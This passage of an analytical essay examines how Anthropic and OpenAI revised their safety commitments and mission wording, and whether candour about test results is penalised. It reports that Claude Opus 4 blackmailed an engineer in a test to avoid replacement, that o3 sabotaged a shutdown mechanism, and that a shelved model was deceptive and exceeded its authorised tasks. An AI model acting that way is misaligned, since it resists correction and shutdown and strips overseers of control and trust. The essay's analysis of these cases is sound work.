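The May 2025 change took effect about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under that level of security. A company that feared a hypocrisy charge would have had a reason to make the change then, but it would also have been checking its requirements before a launch for ordinary reasons. The change wasn't secret, since Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up copies of most revisions, but it was easy to miss, and anyone who relied on the earlier wording had to look for it.

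OpenAI made its change even more quietly. Its older mission statement described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (Ebrahim), Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management, connected the new wording to OpenAI's shift from a nonprofit towards a business focused on profit. Willison (2026) collected the wording from each year's return and explained that it matters because the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a nonprofit deserves its exemption.

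The restructuring explains the edit better than a fear of hypocrisy charges does. OpenAI removed the phrase about financial return at the same time, and that phrase would have been hard to defend once investors expected a share of the profits. The new sentence is also close to one that has been in OpenAI's public charter since 2018, so somebody may have copied the shorter version. Fortune (2026) described the change as removing all safety language from the mission statement. That is true of the sentence in the tax return, but OpenAI kept calling safety "core to our mission" in public, and Florida quoted those words against it the following June.

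### How often OpenAI mentions safety

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. If scandals made the company wary of safety language, mentions should have fallen after 2023, when Italy blocked ChatGPT, or after the resignations and the dispute over exit agreements in May 2024. Instead, "safe" and related words rose from 64 mentions in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. The first part of 2025 had 322, a rate of about 550 a year.

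These are raw counts, so part of the rise may come from OpenAI publishing more or longer articles. They also stop a month before the Raines sued, so they can't show how OpenAI's language changed once families and states began quoting it in court.

Wilfley and colleagues interpret the pattern as a move away from "ethics", but OpenAI had little to abandon, since the word appeared no more than seven times in any year. More usefully for this question, they also found that by mid-2025 OpenAI's articles often contained phrases such as "safety check" and "safety testing". Outsiders can verify claims about testing more easily than claims about values, so OpenAI was using more of the language that a company worried about hypocrisy charges would avoid.

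### Competition, law and politics

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The four companies promote themselves as safe to very different degrees, and Meta had much less to fear from a hypocrisy charge than Anthropic did. The simplest explanation for the changes is therefore pressure from competitors, which all four companies face.

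Competition doesn't fully explain why a developer that doesn't want to pause would rewrite its policy. Anthropic could have left the promise in its policy and broken it later, or invoked the escape clause. Karnofsky considered waiting until then, but worried that other developers would learn they could scrap commitments once they became inconvenient. A company might announce the change early because it fears being caught in a contradiction or because it sincerely wants to be honest, and the announcement would look the same either way.

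Claims Journal (2026) noted that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products when the new mission wording came to light. A cautious lawyer would prefer fewer statements that plaintiffs can quote. But California, New York and the EU have started to require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so these companies can no longer legally stay completely silent, though they can still choose modest commitments.

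Political pressure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's change than the timing suggests. The company published the new policy on the day of Pete Hegseth's ultimatum over military use, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, and Anthropic rejected the ultimatum. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute saw a commercial motive, calling the change a way to show that Anthropic was "open for business". A commercial motive would fit a company preparing to sell shares, but it would also fit Anthropic's own explanation, since both involve keeping up with rivals.

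### Whether candour is penalised

Developers might also stop publishing unflattering test results if doing so hurts them more than staying silent would. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a 120-page safety report that described an experiment set in a fictional company. Testers gave the model emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and they designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or resort to manipulation. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead.

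Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported headlines saying that Anthropic's model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". People on social media also objected to another test, in which the model reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities, and some said the results made them distrust Anthropic as well as the model. Much of this criticism was about the model's behavior, and few people seem to have blamed Anthropic for publishing the results. But the company could have avoided both kinds of criticism by publishing less, so the distinction hardly matters to it.

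Goldman feared that other companies would learn to disclose less. The examples in her article don't show that they did, because they came before the backlash. Google had published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report weeks after releasing the model in March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April with no report. Any harm from the Opus 4 coverage didn't stop Anthropic from becoming more open in some respects. It later committed to regular risk reports and disclosed its own break-ins.

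Keeping quiet wouldn't have been completely safe either. Days after the Opus 4 report, the research group Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. As outsiders test models more, developers gain less by withholding bad results, and a developer that publishes first can at least explain how the experiment worked.

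The people who benefit from candour are often different from those who react badly to it. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, as saying that people like him need this information but are a small minority. The same report may therefore earn a developer the trust of a few thousand specialists and alarm millions of other people.

### Claims that outsiders can check

A developer can let outsiders check its safety claims instead of saying less. Checking makes true claims more believable and false ones more likely to be exposed. Suppose verification raises the benefit of a claim from 5 to 8, while exposure still subtracts 20. A careful developer with a 10 percent chance of exposure gains 6 on average. A careless one with a 50 percent chance loses 2, so it should decline to be checked. Verified claims can therefore distinguish between developers that would all use the same slogan, though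 these numbers are invented too.

Williams and Freund worried, among other things, that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework" under its new policy. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one.

In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring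 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review supported Anthropic's claim but undermined the flattering explanation for it. Someone who read only the public report could not have known this, so such checks depend on private access. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Those assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

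Neither company has stopped talking about safety, and both have made it easier for others to contradict them. But they still decide which outsiders to admit and on what terms. A developer could end an arrangement after an unwelcome report, and will have the most incentive to do so when the findings are worst.

OpenAI also acted on its own standards when doing so was expensive. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the company by weeks but did not lose it its place in the market. Florida had already accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o past its safety testers, and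 releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have given the state a stronger example. Fear of having its promises quoted in court may have helped OpenAI keep to its standards in this case.
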